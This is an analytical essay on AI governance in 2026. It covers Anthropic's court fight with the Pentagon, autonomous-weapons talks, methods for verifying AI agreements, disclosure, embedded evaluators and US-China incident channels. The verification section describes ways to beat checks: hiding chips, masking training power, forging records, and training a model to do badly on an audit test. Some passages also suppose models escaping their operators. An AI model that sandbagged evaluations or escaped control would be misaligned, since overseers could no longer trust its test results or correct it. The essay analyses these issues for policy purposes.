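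The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's ruling against the other designation also remains in force. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and that the case was still open in November.

The hearings in Washington bear out Deeks's low expectations of judges, though she had hoped that courts might push the government towards explainable AI. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. She and Katsas treated its unpredictability as a reason to trust the Pentagon's judgement. In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation,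 partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk.

If a model's unpredictability is a reason for judges not to second-guess its removal, it is also a reason for them not to assume that the armed forces can use it safely. The court did not have to consider the second point because nobody had sued over a use of Claude.

### Whether a contract can do the work of a law

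Anthropic's terms set two limits that Congress had not enacted in that form. The terms also led to proceedings in open court, where the government had to give reasons. Patel predicted in 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to restrain national security agencies, because they were lobbying for more military AI and less regulation. Anthropic's refusal is evidence against that prediction, but the punishment may make the next refusal less likely, as the company argues in its petition to the appeals court, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

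The Pentagon's supporters also have a democratic argument. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. An army also has good reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw a tool in the middle of a campaign.

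That objection is a strong one against letting private companies set the rules permanently, whatever the merits of these particular rules. A contract binds only one supplier, and that supplier can loosen its terms, as Anthropic did. The customer can also switch to a less scrupulous competitor. And a company can't easily tell how an agency uses its model on a classified network, so it may not know about violations.

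But "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does. No American statute generally forbids autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve them. Agencies can also buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine millions of such records into profiles of individuals.

Congress could remove most of the conflict by writing the limits into law. If a statute required human approval for particular kinds of attack, a contract for "any lawful use" would bind every supplier to that requirement, and the Pentagon would no longer depend on the views of one chief executive. Until then, contract terms are a substitute. They can delay a use and prompt debate about it, but the public can't learn from them whether the government has stopped.

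### Less tested weapons and the cost of failure

Deeks assumes that law and values constrain China less than they constrain the United States, and she acknowledges that competition pushes Washington to use more AI sooner. Many American officials go further and expect China to gain an advantage by fielding weapons that American rules would hold back.

A country with weaker legal constraints won't necessarily accept unreliable weapons. A commander who cares nothing for civilians still wants missiles to hit the right ships, and many Chinese defence specialists have published doubts about whether their country's systems are ready. Deeks describes Chinese AI only as "maybe less tested, maybe less verified", and sees a possible American advantage in that. The armed forces want weapons that won't attack their own side, and foreign governments may prefer to buy systems with a record of careful testing.

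Past weapons show how much harm poor testing can do. The American Mark 14 torpedo was so secret and costly that the Navy barely tested it with live warheads before the Second World War. It ran too deep, and its detonators often failed. The Navy did not correct the main faults until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years after entering the war, partly because its weapons experts blamed the submarine crews. Automation adds another danger, because operators may have too little time to catch a system's mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British and an American jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Each battery had a human crew, but the one that fired on the British jet had about a minute to decide.

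Speed can still be worth more than reliability. Suppose two armies enter a year-long war and each can build 1,000 drones a month. One fields them at once, and 40% hit their targets. The other raises the rate to 60% by testing first, but builds no drones until testing is finished. If testing takes more than four months, the first army hits more targets over the year.

| Length of testing | Hits by the untested drones | Hits by the tested drones |
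|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| 4 months | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 6 months | 4,800 | 3,600 |

In this example, testing is worthwhile if it takes less than four months. But the example counts only hits. It leaves out what the first army would learn from combat and use to improve its drones, which favours early use. It also leaves out the harm a miss can do, such as killing the army's own soldiers or civilians or hitting a country that was not in the war, which favours testing.

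The claim about rivals is therefore most persuasive for cheap, expendable weapons in a war already under way, where each failure does little harm and developers can learn from it. It is much weaker for systems that guard against missile attacks, choose targets in crowded cities or answer cyber attacks automatically. One early mistake in these systems could do more harm than a few months of delay, and a country that copied a reckless rival would risk the same accidents.

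### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, governments hesitate to accept limits on military AI that a less conscientious enemy could exploit. This race argument shaped the outcome of a UN arms conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

The conference brought together members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to such an agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

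The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that Israel also opposed early binding rules. The delegates gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international text, and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding.

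The American position on autonomous weapons is more defensible than the label "killer robots" suggests. Deeks considers it reasonable to argue that these weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than tired or vengeful soldiers, though she doubts anyone can be confident of this yet. But a government can make this argument for years without publishing the test results that would show whether its weapons meet that standard.

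China's position falls between the two camps. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that Beijing supports a binding agreement, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. That lets China endorse a treaty while keeping plenty of room to delay one. Reporters and campaigners mainly blamed American and Russian opposition for the weak result in Geneva, so an American official can't easily cite this episode as proof that China alone prevents restraint.

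Even if governments agree on a text, it might not constrain them much. A draft under discussion in March required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The phrase resembles the wording of the Pentagon directive and has the same weakness, because each government could decide for itself what was appropriate.

The choice between a binding and a voluntary text also affects oversight at home. The United States could join a binding protocol only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so officials would have to explain to senators what the rules meant for American weapons. A president could endorse voluntary norms and later abandon them without a vote in Congress. Some former officers and other observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block an agreement. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s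 and won a treaty that most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

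## Proposals for checking a rival without giving away secrets

A careful government could slow down more safely if it knew its rival was slowing down too. It could learn this through verification, in which one party checks that another keeps its commitments. But an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating can also expose the host's secrets, and AI secrets are unusually easy to carry away.

### Why arms control is rare

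The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals spend so much on weapons when both would be better off agreeing to build fewer. Their explanation runs roughly like this:

1. Two rivals would both gain from limiting a weapon, because each would save the cost of building it.
2. Each would gain more by cheating while the other complied, so neither will agree unless it can detect cheating early enough to respond.
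3. To detect cheating, inspectors have to see the other side's forces or factories.
4. What they see can help their own country attack, by showing where the forces are and how to defeat them.
5. If exposing cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, the two sides can't reach an agreement.

A deal is possible only if both states can allow enough access to expose cheating without endangering themselves.

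Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors, because in the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American and Soviet satellites, by contrast, could count missile silos without anyone going inside one, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their missiles.

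A large data centre, like a missile silo, is visible from space, so a government reveals little by admitting that it exists. But an inspector who goes inside learns how the building gets its power and cooling, which would help someone planning to sabotage it.

Showing inspectors a model's weights is riskier than showing them a missile, because someone could copy the weights and leave with the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

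Training methods are even harder to protect, because an inspector can remember them. An idea that makes training much more efficient might take a page to write down, and searching inspectors as they leave would not stop them from taking it.

Even honest inspections might not settle who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

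### Checks that reveal less

Engineers hope to design checks that settle one question without revealing anything else. Nuclear researchers have built prototype devices that measure a warhead and show only whether it matches an agreed type.

RAND's 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. But nobody had yet built or properly tested much of the technology.

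Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that many of the best technical methods were not yet feasible, and argued that physical inspections could often replace them. That may be true, but it brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, since physical inspections are what rivals are most afraid to allow.

Chip location is the simplest thing to check. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early. In 2025 Nvidia built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays, so this check is closer to practical use than the others.

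A cheater could extract a chip's key and use a nearby machine to answer for a chip on another continent. A government could also hide unregistered chips, which will become easier as China makes more of its own. Even if inspectors know where a chip is, they would need something like the attached devices in RAND's plan to learn what it is doing, and no two rival governments yet trust such a device.

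The chip count may not have to be perfect. Suppose a training run would take three months on all of a country's AI chips. If the government hid a tenth of them, the same run would take 30 months on the hidden chips. That is far longer than any current estimate of the American lead, and it would give inspectors time to notice. This reassurance weakens over time, though, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

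Outsiders can also observe energy consumption without seeing a model. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Esha Choukse and colleagues, 2025) uses data from working systems to show that power use swings sharply when tens of thousands of chips train one model. The chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Requests from millions of separate users should produce a less regular pattern, so outsiders might be able to use a meter to distinguish training from ordinary use.

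The study tested ways to smooth those swings, which can damage the power grid, with software, chip design and equipment in the data centre. A cheat could use the same techniques to disguise a training run, and would have an innocent reason for installing them. Small sites are also hard to spot. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, 10,000 chips use 15 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary data centre. Nobody has yet built a meter that can reliably identify training when the operator is trying to hide it.

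In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way that training records could show whether a developer did what it declared. While a model trains, the developer saves copies of it at intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the weights. Later the inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun those parts of the training on a secure computer and check that each produces the next fingerprint.

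If a developer falsified a share f of the intervals and inspectors reran n of them, the chance of catching at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the intervals were false, 300 reruns would catch the developer about 95% of the time. In practice, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to distinguish rounding differences from fraud. Neither of the 2025 reports describes a system ready for use on a frontier model. The method also can't detect a run on undeclared chips that left no records with the inspectors, so it depends on a roughly accurate chip count.

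Protected computers could let one side test the other's model without seeing its weights. *Attestable Audits*, by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues (2025), describes a prototype that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner should not be able to read. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test. The computer then produces a signed result, and neither side sees the other's material. The prototype worked on common benchmarks with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

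Such computers are not yet secure enough for use between hostile states. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the keys used to sign such results from Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access, which a government hosting the computer would have, and less than $1,000 of equipment. Keeping the computer in a building that both sides guard would be safer, but nobody has set one up for frontier models. A rival could also cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses, or by training a model to do badly on the test.

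A combination of these checks would be much harder to beat than any single one. A rival that cheated would have to hide the chips and their electricity use, forge the records, and keep every employee quiet. The checks seem best suited to rules about large training runs, which need a lot of equipment. They would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on a particular training method, because a developer could try the method on a small number of chips.

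### What a developer can safely publish

A rival can learn things through inspection, but developers also publish a good deal, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. People who warn that openness helps China and people who want more openness often discuss very different disclosures as if they were the same.

| What a developer publishes | Does it help a rival compete? | Does it make the rival safer? |
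|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Usually a little | Yes, if the rival uses them |
| Incidents | A little, if the report omits technical details | Yes, because it can look for the same fault |
| Capabilities | Somewhat, by showing what is possible and who is ahead | Only indirectly |
| Open weights | A lot, if the model is better than the rival's own | Not by itself |

A safety method can also be a competitive advantage, so a company may want to keep it secret. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Publication is still usually worthwhile for a government worried about accidents anywhere in the world, since a Chinese laboratory that loses control of a model could harm Americans too.

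Disclosure of capabilities is the hardest kind to judge, because in the race models it can either calm or intensify a race. Capabilities are also often what voters and legislators most need to know about. One compromise is to tell the public what kind of danger an AI model poses and give the detailed scores only to officials.

Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, similarly recommends standard reports on each model's risks, stricter duties for more dangerous models, and no requirement to reveal proprietary code. He argues that secrecy in an arms race leaves a government unable to see where advanced AI is used in its own country. This is a good reply to officials who think of secrecy only as protection. But his standard report would include both performance scores and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, so it would have to separate information that helps the public from information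 that helps a competitor.

Publishing a model's weights is separate from these kinds of openness. A company can release the weights without disclosing anything about the model's training or accidents, as many Chinese developers do, or publish its safety research and incident reports while keeping the weights private. Releasing weights, unlike the other disclosures, gives others the model itself, and nobody can recall the copies if a serious fault is found. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the treatment of open-source models among the issues the two governments still need to address in talks.

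A state can also offer knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the bargain can be self-enforcing without perfect monitoring. When the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The United States could share medical or safety research with China in exchange for limits on the riskiest training. This would be politically difficult because Washington is trying to reduce what Chinese companies learn from American ones.

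### Amodei's three steps

The first step in Amodei's plan of September 2026 is to embed evaluators in AI companies, which needs no foreign government's consent. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments; export controls would stay in place in the meantime.

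Amodei says that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord had advocated similar steps across the industry.

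Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn to apply for jobs there, and argues that evaluators paid well by the company's backers would have a reason to be lenient. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

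METR's visit to OpenAI supports part of this criticism, since OpenAI chose which period the investigators examined and what they could publish. But the investigators uncovered a lot, so evaluators can be useful even without legal power. Amodei has also moved towards Karpf's position. His November essay proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on speed.

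A law would still have to stop companies from choosing or dismissing their own examiners. American national banks pay fees to a federal regulator, which employs the examiners and decides where to send them. The same arrangement could work for AI, and it would also answer Karpf's larger question about who should hold this power, because legislators could question the regulator and change its instructions.

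Embedded evaluators would, however, be a poor way to police an agreement with China. They see training methods, which are the secrets a state most needs to keep from a rival. An American evaluator who leaks these methods can go to prison, but a Chinese inspector would take knowledge of them back to China. China also has little reason to trust an American evaluator's claim that American companies are complying. At least at first, such an agreement would therefore have to rely mostly on checks that reveal less, such as counting chips.

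### Objections to the China premise

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much time as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" because those projects would take risks that American companies prevent, and that it could give China military dominance even if nothing went wrong. Anthropic similarly argues for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, to give them a commanding lead by 2028.

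Bauschard thinks Amodei's argument about China contradicts his argument about safety. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but he assumes that China's AI will keep obeying the state. The two views are partly compatible, since an army could use AI drones effectively for years before losing control of a stronger system. But the contradiction still weakens the case for rushing to build the systems most likely to escape.

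Bauschard's other warning applies to the export controls. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A large lead could therefore provide time for safety work but also give China a reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and advises Washington not to provoke it.

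The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, which underlies the controls, that whoever first reaches something like human-level AI wins. Amodei can answer that even a government unsure of this has reason not to let a rival get there first. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some lead, but not for assuming that China would be more careless. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side, for its part, has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

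Export controls also complicate verification. If China trains its models on American chips, an agreement could use location checks and security features that American companies build in. If the controls push China to rely on its own chips, American inspectors would have to trust Chinese hardware or persuade Beijing to attach foreign devices to it. But if the controls leave China with fewer chips, it has fewer to hide. Washington could also offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections.

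### The American and Chinese hotline

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) briefly reports the same two points.

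According to these accounts, the governments committed to creating a channel and continuing to talk, but neither has to report anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

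Nuclear agreements are stronger models. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. After Chernobyl, an international convention required states to report the time, place and nature of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border. A similar rule for AI could require an alert whenever a model escapes its operators' control and enters a computer system in another country, and the sender could leave out how the model did so.

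The hotline could still be useful without such a duty. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces. But the hotline gives a government no way to check whether the message it receives is true.

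Such talks are also fragile. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

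In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help both countries find dangers and reveal little about how to build a model. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

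Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. The report is unconfirmed, and even if it is accurate, the two sides would still have to decide what the guardrails are. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

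Some American groups want the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes using it to define urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would give a later president the option of an agreement without committing anyone to one now. Because verification equipment takes time to build and test, waiting to start until both governments want a deal could delay the deal by years.

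The published statements also leave legislatures out. Under them, Chinese officials could learn of a serious American incident before Congress does. Congress could address this by requiring the executive to tell the congressional intelligence committees about every alert it sends or receives.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Accounts of who signed differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

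The text on the Dutch government's site mixes promises with much weaker statements.

| Who | What they commit to do | What they only recognise, or do "where appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; be able to shut down models they control, even during training | Support outside evaluation; address the removal of safeguards from open-weight models |
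| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Make clear in law who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| All signatories | Create a common framework for evaluation; publish findings that are not sensitive | Strengthen incident reporting; explore whether a new mechanism would help |

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes immediate results in incident reporting and verification as urgent but sets no deadline for either. It also makes a firmer promise about capabilities than about the details of incident reporting, even though capabilities are among the more useful things for a rival to know and incident details would do more to make rivals safer.

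The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no effective means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Its signatories promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so its effect depends largely on each country's laws. A company that broke this promise in a country without a relevant law would probably face only embarrassment.

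The promise to protect whistleblowers may be the most useful for verification. An employee can reveal a secret training run that satellites and power meters miss, without giving a foreign inspector access to the weights. But the governments of the two countries that build most frontier models did not sign, so the promise doesn't bind them to protect the employees most likely to know about such a run.
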